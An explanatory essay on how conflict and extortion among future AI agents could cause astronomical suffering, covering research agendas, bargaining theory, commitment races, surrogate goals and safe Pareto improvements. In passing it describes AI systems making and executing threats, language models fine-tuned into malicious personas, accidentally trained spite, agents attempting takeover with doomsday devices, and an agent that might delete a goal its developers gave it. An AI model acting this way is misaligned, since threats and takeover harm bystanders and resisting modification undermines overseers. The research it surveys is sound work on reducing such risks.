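# Cooperation and conflict avoidance among future agents as a way to reduce suffering

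## The Center's question and how conflict could cause suffering

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale, large enough to matter even when compared with the whole of the long-term future. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, knows of fewer than 50 people worldwide who study such risks. The two research groups that matter most here are the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Tobias Baumann, who founded CRS with Magnus Vinding, described its purpose as working out how best to reduce severe suffering, taking all sentient beings into account. CLR is a London charity that concentrates on advanced artificial intelligence. According to its *Transparency* page, it began as a project of the Swiss Effective Altruism Foundation.

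Conflict comes up in several places on CRS's public list of open research questions. Under "agential s-risks", the heading for harm that someone causes on purpose, CRS writes that better cooperation and a lower risk of severe future conflict seem robustly beneficial. It then asks: "Are there practical opportunities to achieve this, or is it too intractable?" Under powerful new technology, CRS grants that advanced AI systems will be far more capable than people and asks what anyone can do now about "catastrophic bargaining failures". A bargaining failure is an outcome, such as a war or an executed threat, that is worse for all parties than some settlement open to them. CRS refers readers to CLR's research agenda for details. Both questions were still on the list, worded this way, in November 2025.

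If future AI systems reason better than people do, they may also negotiate better, so it is not obvious how much work done today would help them.

In this literature, an agent is anything that pursues goals and can act on them, including AI systems, states, companies, and people who use AI tools to plan or fight. In *How can we reduce s-risks?*, Baumann (2021) wants rules against extortion (threatening harm to make a target concede something) to cover nations, multinational companies and entirely new types of actor. Threats follow much the same logic for all of these agents, but the remedies differ, since a treaty can bind a state while an AI system's conduct depends largely on how its developers train it.

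### Side effects and intended harm

The word "cosmically" is based on estimates of how many minds could exist in the future. Sotala and Gloor, in *Superintelligent AI and Suffering Risks*, cite a figure of 10^25 minds supported by a single star, and the possibility that humanity eventually colonises tens of millions of galaxies. If even a small fraction of those lives went terribly, the suffering would far exceed all the suffering on Earth so far. Populations of that size would probably be digital, and philosophers disagree about whether digital minds could suffer, so the largest estimates of future suffering depend on an assumption that may be false.

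In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni uses Baumann's scheme to sort s-risks by how they come about. In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a side effect of pursuing some other goal. For example, a civilisation spread across many star systems might use astronomical numbers of digital beings for its computations and find that designing workers that do not suffer would take a lot of resources. CRS notes that the agents responsible may not know about the suffering, may not care about it, or may prefer a kinder method but be unwilling to spend the resources on it.

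An agential s-risk is one in which an agent causes harm intentionally. An AI system that creates huge numbers of suffering minds because a rival has refused its demand would be a case. (DiGiovanni also lists natural s-risks, such as the suffering of wild animals on other planets, which involve no agent and play little part in what follows.)

Suffering counts as intentional here even when it isn't caused out of malice. DiGiovanni points out that AI systems in conflict might create suffering as a tactic although none of them wants harm for its own sake. The agential class therefore includes both suffering caused by sadists and suffering used as a bargaining tactic. Work on cooperation is mostly aimed at the second kind, because a sadist has no reason to accept a peaceful settlement in which nobody suffers.

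### From a dispute to an executed threat

The path to suffering starts with an ordinary dispute, in which two agents want something that they cannot both have in full. Baumann suggests that they might fight over space, because no coherent global framework governs it and large-scale settlement without rules could lead to severe conflict.

The Center for Reducing Suffering describes how agents in an escalating war might deliberately threaten worst-case outcomes to force the other side to yield. An invented example shows why such threats might become extreme. Suppose that if the target gives in, it loses 10 units of whatever it values and the threatener gains 10. If the threat is carried out, the target loses 100 and the threatener loses 1. A target that simply compares expected losses gives in when it thinks the chance of the threat being carried out is above 10 per cent, because a 10 per cent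 chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 10. If the threatened harm is ten times worse, the threshold drops to 1 per cent. A larger threat can therefore make up for weaker credibility, unless its size makes it harder to believe.

A threatener gains most by threatening something that the target values highly and that the threatener can easily damage. For a company, that might be its data or its factories. For an agent with altruistic values, it might be the welfare of others, including beings who have no part in the dispute. If the target cares about suffering wherever it occurs, the threatener can hurt it by creating suffering anywhere, and can create more as its technology improves. Nobody would gain by threatening to create suffering if the target were indifferent to it.

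An agent with wider moral concern is less likely to cause suffering through neglect, but it also cares about more things that others could threaten to harm. Baumann, who favours widening moral concern, warns that doing so could backfire and names severe conflict involving altruistic movements as a possible source of s-risks.

Next, the target refuses. It may think the threat is a bluff, and it may also have a policy of never giving in. Such a policy makes sense because each concession encourages others to try extortion too, which is how *Factors of extortion scenarios* explains the common intuition against giving in. In ordinary trade, the same effect is a reason to agree, since a successful deal invites more deals.

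The last step, carrying out the threat, is the strangest. In the example, if the threatener carries out the threat after the target refuses, the threatener loses 1 unit and the target loses 100. If they had left things as they were, both would have been at zero. If the target had handed over half of what was asked, it would have lost 5 and the threatener would have gained 5. Carrying out the threat is worse for both than either alternative, and DiGiovanni accepts that an AI system would have an incentive to avoid such an outcome. A threatener might still go ahead because it had committed itself in advance, or because backing down would make its later threats less believable. Why capable agents would let matters get that far is a question for bargaining theory, and the case for worrying about this path depends heavily on the answer.

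The Cold War is the nearest precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other's cities for decades, credibly enough to shape policy on both sides, but neither carried out its threats. This shows that states will risk enormous harm to strengthen a bargaining position, and it is also some evidence that conflicts do not easily reach the point where such threats are carried out.

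### Whether conflict is the main danger

In its 2020 agenda, CLR ranked conflict among the most important, tractable and neglected sources of s-risk. It thought that threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI systems or by people with AI assistance, might be among the largest sources of expected suffering. Expected suffering is the amount of suffering multiplied by its probability, so an unlikely event can rank high if it is bad enough. Baumann likewise calls threats one of the most plausible ways that worst-case outcomes could happen.

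Part of the reasoning is that intelligence alone may not keep very capable AI systems from fighting. DiGiovanni argues that, to the extent such systems behave as rational players in the game-theoretic sense, the known causes of conflict between rational humans apply to them too. Another part is that far fewer people work on conflict between AI systems than on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their designers intend.

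Another argument works by elimination. An AI system that cares nothing for humans might kill them or push them aside, but keeping them alive in misery would serve few goals. An AI system that wants suffering for its own sake seems unlikely to arise by accident. That leaves threats, because a threatener can have a reason to cause suffering without caring about it either way.

The elimination is too quick in two places. It covers only human suffering and leaves out other minds that an indifferent system might find useful, such as digital workers or the creatures inside a detailed simulation of evolution. Their suffering would be an incidental s-risk, the kind that arises from indifference. Malign goals are also more plausible than the argument assumes. DiGiovanni describes "near misses", in which training almost succeeds in giving a system concern for suffering but gets the direction wrong.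 OpenAI once had a harmless version of this, when a bug caused a language model to maximise the poorly rated outputs its developers had meant to minimise. The Center on Long-Term Risk also contributed to experiments in which language models fine-tuned on narrow examples of bad behaviour took on malicious personas in a much wider range of situations.

Historical examples also suggest that incidental harm is the larger source of suffering. Slavery and factory farming have caused immense suffering, mainly as a by-product of getting something cheaply. DiGiovanni estimates that at least 10 billion land animals have been killed for meat each year since 1970, rising to about 70 billion by 2020. No executed threat has caused harm near that scale. The deliberate atrocities of dictators are precedents for agential harm, but they resulted more from malevolence and unchecked power than from failed bargaining.

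Defenders of the agential side can reply that deliberate harms may be more severe. Someone who makes a threat chooses a harm because it is bad, whereas the severity of a side effect depends on the task that causes it. If a few extreme outcomes account for most expected suffering, that difference could outweigh the historical record. CRS lists this as an open question, along with whether most future suffering will be incidental, and nobody has published numbers that would settle either.

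Serious threats may also be rare. Baumann observes that societies ban extortion and that the ban appears to work fairly well. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* finds that extortion works well only when several conditions hold at once, including that the threatener stands to gain much more than it could lose. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that carrying out a threat probably damages the threatener's standing more often than it helps, though the author is far from sure and mentions the mafia as an exception. But laws need someone to enforce them, and Baumann expects that the rule of law might break down in the extreme scenarios that worry him. Low crime rates under a working government are therefore weak evidence of how rival powers would behave with no authority above them.

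There are two more reasons not to rank the routes with any confidence. DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction, and cites the lack of direct evidence as a general reason to think s-risks are improbable. The Center for Reducing Suffering thinks scenarios nobody has foreseen may make up a significant share of the total s-risk.

So the evidence does not show that conflict is the largest source of expected suffering. It is easier to defend the claims that conflict is a coherent route to an s-risk, that it requires no malice, and that few people work on it. These claims are enough to justify CRS's question, because better cooperation would be worth having even if most future suffering were incidental.

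### CLR's agenda in 2020 and its work in 2026

Jesse Clifton wrote the 2020 agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, which has six parts. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

- Strategy and governance: will one actor dominate when transformative AI arrives, or will several compete, and which is safer? A single dominant actor has nobody left to fight, but research on the balance of power between states does not give such a simple answer.
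- Credibility: how could AI systems make credible commitments, promises or threats that others have good reason to believe, for instance by letting one another read their source code? The same ability would help both contracts and extortion.
- Peaceful bargaining mechanisms: which strategies avoid destructive conflict and are also ones that each party would prefer to fighting? One proposal here is the surrogate goal, a goal an agent adopts to draw threats away from what it originally cared about.
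- Contemporary AI architectures: what can researchers learn about failures of cooperation from present-day learning systems, especially when several of them train together?
- Humans in the loop: how do people behave when they supervise AI systems or bargain with them?
- Foundations of rational agency: how should agents with limited computing power decide, and what should they do when their choices are correlated with those of agents they cannot affect?

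The Center on Long-Term Risk's interests then shifted in stages. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* kept conflict between AI systems as the main concern but turned to properties that make a system more likely to start or escalate conflict, including spite, vengefulness, a taste for risk and a tendency to make large threats. The Center's *2025 Plans* assigned most of that year's research effort to experiments with language models, partly to build working relationships with AI companies.

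The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* made a bigger change by extending the concern to motives for creating suffering outside conflict, such as sadism and punitiveness. CLR said it chose a broadly useful research topic because no specific path to catastrophe stood out as particularly likely. This is a more cautious position than it took in 2020.

By December 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had marked the persona agenda as superseded on its *Research* page. Two agendas now cover most of its work. One is on malevolent AI, systems that would deliberately create suffering if they had the chance. The other is on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), changes to the parties' bargaining strategies that leave none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. CLR lists the 2020 agenda under earlier research but says that agenda still influences its priorities,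 especially the SPI work.

Conflict therefore remains on CLR's programme, but in a much narrower form than in Clifton's agenda, which ranged from the balance of power to decision theory. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* focuses on one family of remedies, safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), and on how AI developers or the systems they build might rule them out by mistake. The plan is to test current models for such mistakes, work on the unsolved theory, and prepare to hand some of that theoretical work to AI research assistants. In its *Summer Update 2026*, CLR reported that very limited staff capacity was holding back the SPI work and announced a four-week online course for August, partly to find people to hire.

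## Why capable agents could fail to reach a peaceful settlement

War destroys things the winner would have liked to keep. Two sides that can foresee this should be able to agree on roughly the division a war would produce and share what they save by not fighting. Wars happen anyway, which political scientists call the inefficiency puzzle. CLR's work starts from the answer Fearon (1995) gave in *Rationalist Explanations for War*.

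### A deal that both sides should prefer

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6 and each side loses 20 from the fighting. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 from a fight, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20. Fighting therefore wastes 40, and any split that gives A more than 40 and less than 80 is better for both. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range. For a prize worth 1, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B, where p is A's chance of winning and c_A and c_B are the two sides' losses from fighting. Such a range always exists if fighting causes some loss, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the prize is finely divisible. A gets a bigger share if it is stronger, but its strength alone gives neither side a reason to fight.

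Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, are hard to divide. Fearon accepted that this could cause a war in principle but thought it rare, because the parties can usually add payments or bring in other issues. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that a peaceful deal exists even when the prize is indivisible. The two sides can hold a lottery in which A has a 60 per cent chance of getting the whole prize. The lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, 20 more for each than fighting. (Simulated conflict, a form of SPI, relies on the same idea.) But if B loses the draw, it has nothing, while a fight would still be worth 20 to it, so the lottery works only if something binds the loser to accept the result.

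### Hidden strength and hidden resolve

Now suppose that A estimates its chance of winning at 0.9 and B estimates its own at 0.8. A will accept no less than 70 and B no less than 60, so a prize of 100 cannot satisfy both.

Over-optimism only partly explains why agents fail to settle, because rational agents would notice that their conflicting estimates of who would win cannot both be right. Fearon argues that fully rational agents with the same information would reach the same estimate, so each side must know something the other doesn't. They could share what they know and find a deal, but each also wants good terms and so has a reason to exaggerate its strength, or sometimes to hide it.

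Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It might have won concessions by convincing the Russians of this, but they had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped them defend against it.

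Uncertainty about the other side's willingness to fight can have the same effect even when both agree on the odds. Suppose both accept that A's chance of winning is 0.6, but A does not know whether fighting would cost B 20 or 5. B will settle for 20 if its costs are high but hold out for 35 if they are low. If A demands 65, B accepts either way. If A demands 80, B accepts only if its costs are high, and otherwise they fight and A gets 40. If A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that B's costs are high, demanding 80 is worth 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68 on average, which is more than the safe 65, so A does best by running a 30 per cent risk of war.

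B cannot remove the risk by saying that its costs are low, since it would say so even if they were high. It has to do something that a less determined B would not dare to do, such as mobilising troops, and Fearon points out that such signals can themselves lead to war.

Powell thinks that uncertainty about an opponent is a poor explanation for some conflicts. After a few years of civil war the fighters usually understand each other's strength and resolve, yet many such wars go on much longer. In the 1930s Britain was at first unsure what Hitler wanted, and it went to war after learning enough to be more confident that it could not accept his demands. If Powell is right, AI systems that could share information perfectly would still have a reason to fight in some situations.

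### Power that is about to shift

One such situation arises when one side is growing stronger. Suppose fighting would do only 5 worth of damage to each side, and A's chance of winning is 0.6 now but will soon be 0.9. B can expect 40 − 5 = 35 from fighting now. Both would do better with a permanent split of 60 to 40, but A cannot bind itself to keep it. Once A is stronger, it can expect 90 − 5 = 85 from a fight, so it will reopen any deal that gives it less, and B will end up with at most 15. B therefore does better by attacking now, even though neither side has any secrets.

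Powell derived a general condition for this. Bargaining breaks down when the amount one side can secure by force rises, from one period to the next, by more than fighting would waste. In the example, A's amount rises from 55 to 85, while fighting wastes only 10. The example ignores whatever B could enjoy before the shift, which Powell's model counts. Wars that waste little are more dangerous in this respect, because avoiding them saves less. Fearon notes that a rising state can even gain by giving up some of its new strength, since that may keep its rival from attacking.

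A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem of trust. If the costs are again 20, and A wins with probability 0.85 when it attacks first but only 0.35 when B does, then A needs at least 65 to prefer peace to a surprise attack, and B needs at least 45. Together they need 110, but there is only 100 to divide. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often been enough to start a war, since European leaders had lived in peace with the same military technology before July 1914. It seems more likely to narrow the range of workable deals and so make other disagreements harder to settle.

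*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two explanations to states competing over AI and finds commitment problems the more worrying. A state that expects its rival's AI programme to produce a lasting military lead is in B's position. It may believe that its rival's assurances of peace are sincere today and still doubt that the rival will keep them later.

### Committing before the other side does

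Fearon and Powell mostly assume that two sides will reach a peaceful deal if they know about it and can trust each other to keep it. CLR's researchers think the two sides can fail to reach a deal even then. In the original example, A has a 0.6 chance of winning, fighting costs each side 20, and there are no secrets or shifts in power. Suppose each side locks in a demand for 60 before seeing the other's demand. The demands add up to 120, but only 100 is available, so they fight, and A can expect 40 and B 20.

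Neither side was necessarily foolish. B could have asked for 40, which is compatible with A's demand. If it asks for 60 instead, it gets 60 if A gives way and 20 if A doesn't. That is better on average than a certain 40 if B thinks A is more likely than not to give way.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other must then swerve or crash. Both drivers have this incentive, and if they throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warned that AI systems could race to commit in the same way, each binding itself as early as possible to shape what the others do. They would then commit before they had thought enough.

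A concern for fairness would not necessarily prevent this. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are textbook formulas for a fair division. In the prize example both give A 60 and B 40, but they can give different divisions when the parties' payoffs are less simple. When the two systems meet years later, each judges the other a bully, and they end up in an all-out war.

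Letting the drivers see each other can help or hurt. A driver has little reason to throw out the steering wheel if nobody can see it go, so visibility makes committing more rewarding. But if each driver can watch the other closely, the slower one will see the first wheel go and keep its own. Clifton's 2020 agenda for CLR raised both effects and left open which matters more. The answer probably depends on how quickly agents can commit. Watching helps when a commitment takes a while to build, as a doomsday device would, and helps much less when an agent can commit instantly.

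The rarity of serious threats in present-day society is also evidence against the worry about commitment races. Kokotajlo replies that people behave worse where no authority restrains them, that an AI system might bind itself permanently by altering its own code, and that some systems would have less to fear from retaliation. These replies make commitment races plausible but don't show that they would be common. Kokotajlo accepts that agents also have a motive to learn more before they commit, so the danger depends on how often the motive to commit quickly is stronger.

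### Why an agent would make a threat and carry it out

Extortion can happen even when no prize is in dispute. The threatener offers not to do something it would otherwise have no reason to do. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500 to press, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

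Suppose Alice will press her button if Bob refuses to pay. She gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $500 if he doesn't, so the threat is worth making if she thinks the chance that he pays is above one in three. If Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money at a cost of $1,000 to him, and Alice is sure he would press it in return, a refusal costs her $2,500. She then needs to be about 71 per cent sure that he will pay. Retaliation can therefore deter extortion, but it makes the outcome worse for both if deterrence fails.

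Once Bob has refused to pay, Alice only loses money by carrying out her threat, so he could safely ignore it unless she had committed herself in advance or needed to keep her later threats credible. Either reason can make her threat believable, but it also makes her carry it out when she has misjudged him. Threats can therefore end up being carried out because of the same failures that cause wars. Alice may not know how stubborn Bob is, or she may have committed herself to punishing refusal while he was committing himself never to pay.

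Perfect prediction may seem to stop agents from ever carrying out threats against each other. *Research priorities for preventing threats* explains that if Alice foresees that Bob will pay, she doesn't have to press the button, and if she foresees that he will refuse, she has no reason to threaten him.

This argument does not settle who gets their way. If Bob is certain never to pay, Alice should not threaten him, but if Alice is certain to press the button, Bob should pay. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even when each can simulate the other exactly. *The Blackmail Equation* illustrates this difficulty with the example of a baron who blackmails a countess. The baron succeeds if the countess treats his policy as fixed while he adapts his to hers, but they cannot both be in his position.

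A reader's comment on *Research priorities for preventing threats* makes the stronger objection that an agent can refuse to look at its opponent's code. Alice can commit to making the threat whether or not Bob has sworn never to pay, and she can make this believable by never checking. Bob can likewise refuse to find out whether she is bound to press the button. If they both do this, she presses it. The ability to predict an opponent therefore prevents threats from being carried out only if agents choose to use it, and each may expect a better deal from staying ignorant.

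### Whether greater intelligence would help

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, asked when AGIs would fight. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that can match people across a very wide range of tasks. Destructive conflict would occur by default only if there is no other outcome that all the AGIs would prefer, or if there is one but their abilities are not enough to avoid the conflict.

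Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* lists three possible causes of conflicts that the AGIs themselves see as harmful to their interests: private information, an inability to commit to peace, and miscoordination, which includes incompatible commitments. Clifton believes these cover every way expected utility maximisers could end up in such a conflict, apart from a few implausible cases.

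AGIs might be much better than people at dealing with secrets and broken promises. Two of them could copy themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have the copies report only what the deal requires, so that neither side exposes a weakness. They could also build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Clifton notes that agents who can disclose information and commit in these ways always have at least one efficient outcome that is stable once each expects the other to follow it.

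However, early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can redesign themselves or inspect one another's inner workings. Even if they could make themselves more transparent, doing so might take long enough for a rival to get ahead. Some systems may also be so complex that nobody can establish how willing they are to fight without running simulations that require a lot of computation.

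Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, gives further reasons to doubt that AI systems could verify one another's promises. Early writing on AI safety often pictured systems with compact, readable source code, but modern methods produce large and opaque ones. People have adapted to judging one another's honesty over a shared evolutionary history. AI systems trained separately by different developers would lack such a history, so they could be worse at it. A much more capable arbitrator might verify their promises for them, but Leskelä is unsure how much more capable it would have to be. People are far more capable than a worm with 302 neurons, yet researchers still cannot fully explain its nervous system. The arbitrator would also have to cost less than the deals it made possible were worth.

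More credible commitments can even do harm. Clifton warns that agents whose threats are more credible may commit to carrying them out more often, and reports that some of CLR's internal modelling showed greater losses from conflict as a result. Credibility also does not prevent incompatible commitments, since two agents can each prove that they are bound to demands that cannot both be met. Greater intelligence therefore seems more useful for dealing with secrets and shifts of power than for preventing commitment races.

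The agents' values also affect whether they can settle. Suppose that A is somewhat spiteful and counts every unit B loses as half a unit gained. In the original example, A would then refuse any share below about 53 instead of accepting 40. This leaves a smaller range of deals that both agents would accept, so any secret or shift of power is more likely to eliminate it. Clifton suggests that training could produce spite by accident if developers select the systems that score best relative to their opponents, because harming an opponent then raises a system's relative score. An extremely spiteful agent can lose nothing, by its own values, from conflict, and better bargaining skills would not help in that case.

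### Bargaining between programs

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) sets out a model meant to capture these possibilities. Two AI agents, A and B, want the same resource. Each reports what it demands and what it will do if they fail to agree, such as walk away or start a conflict. Each decides using a procedure, called a program, that can take the other's program into account. For instance, A's program might demand everything if it can prove that B's program would accept, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if B refuses.

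Much of the contest takes place while the agents are still choosing their programs. At any moment an agent can commit to some limit on its program, open or close a channel for learning about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. An agent might close its channel to show that an early, aggressive commitment by its rival cannot influence it. DiGiovanni calls this risky, because the rival might do the same.

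The model leaves out private information, bluffing, reputation and the choices of human developers. It also doesn't assume, as game theory usually does, that the agents will play a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is the best reply to the others' actual strategies. Two locked-in demands for 60 are not an equilibrium, because B would have done better to ask for 40 had it known A's demand. Assuming equilibrium would therefore rule out this clash, unless the agents chose their demands at random.

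In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni argues that the assumption is wrong for AI bargaining, even between agents with fully credible commitments and no private information. B could avoid a clash by reading A's program before choosing its own. But A can write its program to demand more from anyone who has read it, since reading it suggests that B is ready to adapt. Suppose A would then demand 75, leaving B with 25. B now does better to commit to demanding 60 without reading A's program if it thinks the chance that A will give way is more than one in eight. In the earlier comparison with a safe 40, that chance had to be more than one in two. B could instead submit a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash, but A's program can exploit that too.

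DiGiovanni argues that even very capable agents may not arrive at matching demands, because two agents can share a theory of rational choice and still describe the problem differently or give weight to different evidence. An agent could also try to predict another from its past behaviour, but their earlier dealings may have involved lower stakes or stronger outside authority, and the other agent may have changed its views since.

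Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* calls it far-fetched that two states would fight purely because they failed to coordinate, given that they can talk to each other. Powell likewise thinks it is at best a weak explanation of a war to say only that both sides settled into a bad equilibrium when a better one was available. This scepticism is most convincing where both sides want the same outcome and need only reassurance. But in the prize example, A wants 80 of the 100 and B wants 60, so talking does not remove the disagreement, and each has a reason to stop listening first.

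DiGiovanni's argument shows that readable programs and binding promises do not guarantee peace. DiGiovanni does not claim that such clashes are inevitable, or even that risking them must be rational. How often bargaining would fail depends on what the agents believe about each other when they commit, and there is little evidence on that. People often depart from equilibrium even in much simpler games, but it is hard to say how much this tells us about AI systems that can rewrite themselves.

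## Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Some conflicts may break out no matter how skilfully the agents bargain. Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) are meant to make such conflicts less harmful without changing each side's demands. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work at the center in 2016, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, independently considered a similar idea.

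### A harmless target for threats

The term "surrogate goals" comes from a 2017 post by Baumann, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In its main example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays. Alice therefore makes herself also care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across, so that Bob can threaten to make one instead. If she refuses to pay and he makes the sphere, she is horrified but still alive.

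People can't easily change their goals like this, but developers might be able to build such a goal into an AI system. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes a business owner whose AI agent minds a rival burning $100 exactly as much as the rival spending $100 on hostile advertising. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead. If an AI system cares about the suffering of others, a surrogate goal would give rivals something to threaten other than creating more suffering.

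Suppose that when a threat is carried out, the target loses 100 units of value and the threatener loses 10, and that the target gives in 70 per cent of the time. The target's expected loss from executed threats is 0.3 × 100 = 30, and the threatener's is 0.3 × 10 = 3. Now suppose the target adopts a surrogate goal, and that attacking it loses the threatener 9 units and harms nothing the target originally valued. If the target still gives in 70 per cent of the time, its expected loss from executed threats falls from 30 to 0, judged by its original values. The threatener's falls from 3 to 2.7, which gives it a small reason to threaten the surrogate goal instead. The target still hands over resources as often as before, and Baumann accepts that surrogate goals do nothing about this.

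The scheme depends on the target being equally willing to concede to either threat. Suppose the demand is worth 20 to the threatener. The original threat then brings it 0.7 × 20 − 3 = 11 on average, and the surrogate threat brings 14 − 2.7 = 11.3. If the target gave in to surrogate threats only half the time, a surrogate threat would bring 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, and the threatener would go back to the original threat. If the target gave in 90 per cent of the time, a surrogate threat would bring 18 − 0.9 = 17.1. That would deflect the original threats but also attract new ones from people who would otherwise have left the target alone.

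Baumann therefore wants surrogate goals to make threats neither more nor less attractive. If a goal made them less attractive, threateners would have a reason to punish any agent who adopted it, by attacking what that agent originally valued. The goal should also concern something rare, so that it doesn't distract the agent in ordinary life. Finally, it should come in degrees. If bigger spheres are worse, a threatener who wants to raise the stakes can threaten a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

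Yudkowsky objected that the modified agent would not want to stay modified. It now hates platinum spheres, so it has a reason to protect itself by adopting another surrogate goal or deleting this one. Baumann replies that the agent could also value keeping its new goals, though it isn't clear how to build that in without blocking useful changes. DiGiovanni points out that an agent may not need new goals. It is enough for the agent to concede to a surrogate threat exactly as often as it would to an equally credible threat against its original goal that was slightly worse for the threatener to carry out.

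### When the threatener knows more than the target

The example assumed that everyone knew which threat would do the threatener less harm if carried out. A threatener may have private information about this, such as how third parties would react. If the original threat would do it less harm, it will make that one, and the surrogate goal achieves nothing.

*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) shows that a fully credible surrogate goal raises the target's expected payoff by p × T × P, where p is the chance that the threatener carries out its threat, T is the harm to the target, and P is the chance that the surrogate goal is the easier target. For example, if p is 0.3 and T is 100, the gain is 30 when P is 1 and 15 when P is 0.5.

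The target can raise P by lowering the cost of attacking its surrogate goal, but this strengthens the threatener's bargaining position. In Baumann's illustration, the costs of the two threats vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. When their average costs are equal, P is 50 per cent. Lowering the surrogate threat's average cost by 2 raises P to about 92 per cent and multiplies the expected bargaining loss by about 3.6. With p and T as above, the higher P is worth almost 13 more to the target, while the extra bargaining loss is less than 1. If T were small, the extra loss could outweigh the gain. The threats that matter for s-risks have a very large T, so a target that wanted to prevent them could reasonably give up a fair amount of bargaining power.

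### Changing what happens when bargaining fails

Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer published a more general and formal version of the idea in 2022, under the name safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). DiGiovanni defines an SPI as a transformation f of the agents' strategies. Given a set of strategy combinations, each with one strategy per agent, f is an SPI for that set if every agent does at least as well under f(s) as under s, for every combination s in the set. The improvement is safe in that nobody has to predict which of these combinations the agents would have used.

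One SPI is simulated conflict, in which the agents agree beforehand to simulate any war and honour the result. If A and B each lock in a demand for 60 of the prize of 100, they still clash, but the simulated war destroys nothing. It therefore works like Powell's lottery and leaves both better off than a real war would.

DiGiovanni gives a more drastic example. Two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor system, and each will attempt a takeover if they fail to agree. A's program demands a 50 per cent share no matter what. B's program demands 80 per cent and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands are incompatible, so B triggers the device. Each agent could instead submit a renegotiation program, which works as follows:

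1. It checks whether the other side has also submitted a renegotiation program. If not, it does what the original program would have done, including triggering the device in B's case.
2. If so, it still makes its original demand, 50 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B.
3. If the other side refuses, it proposes a fallback, which here is that both attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. If the two proposals match, both programs carry out the fallback.

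The agents still fight, and one of them may lose everything, but they avoid the outcome that is worst for both.

A never has to accept that 80 per cent is fair, and B never has to accept 50. This is an advantage over proposals that ask agents to adopt a common standard of fairness, since even very capable agents might not agree on one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives the example of two countries disputing a seaway that melting ice has made navigable. Each may expect to get about 5 from the dispute, but together they can get at most 7. No fixed deal would satisfy both, but an SPI can, because it improves on whatever outcome they would otherwise have reached.

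Keeping an AI system's demands the same also avoids two ways an attempt to reduce conflict could backfire. If developers taught the system to stand firm, it might demand more and clash more often with others that did the same. If they taught it to be accommodating, others could exploit it.

### Whether the other side would believe it

Bob will threaten the sphere only if he believes that Alice cares about it. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people learn what others value largely by watching what they do, but a surrogate goal should have no effect on behaviour unless someone makes a threat. The better it meets that standard, the less evidence there is that Alice has it. Alice also has a reason to hide the goal once she has it, because anyone who knows about it can use it against her.

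Developers could avoid this problem by giving an AI system its surrogate goal from the start and letting others inspect the system. Inspection might not be good enough, for the reasons Leskelä gave for doubting that AI systems could verify one another's promises. Baumann notes that if Bob remains unconvinced, Alice is at least no worse off, since she responds to death threats as she did before.

Some SPIs don't require looking inside anyone's mind. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version of Chicken in which the second player can also concede outright. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second player 0, so the second player would never normally do it. Before the real game, the players commit to particular actions and payments for each possible pair of written answers. Each player then writes "dare" or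 "swerve" on a piece of paper. If the first writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", for instance, the second player concedes and the first gives the second 3 of the 8. The table gives the payoffs to the first and second player.

| Choices | Original game | Game played on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
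| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

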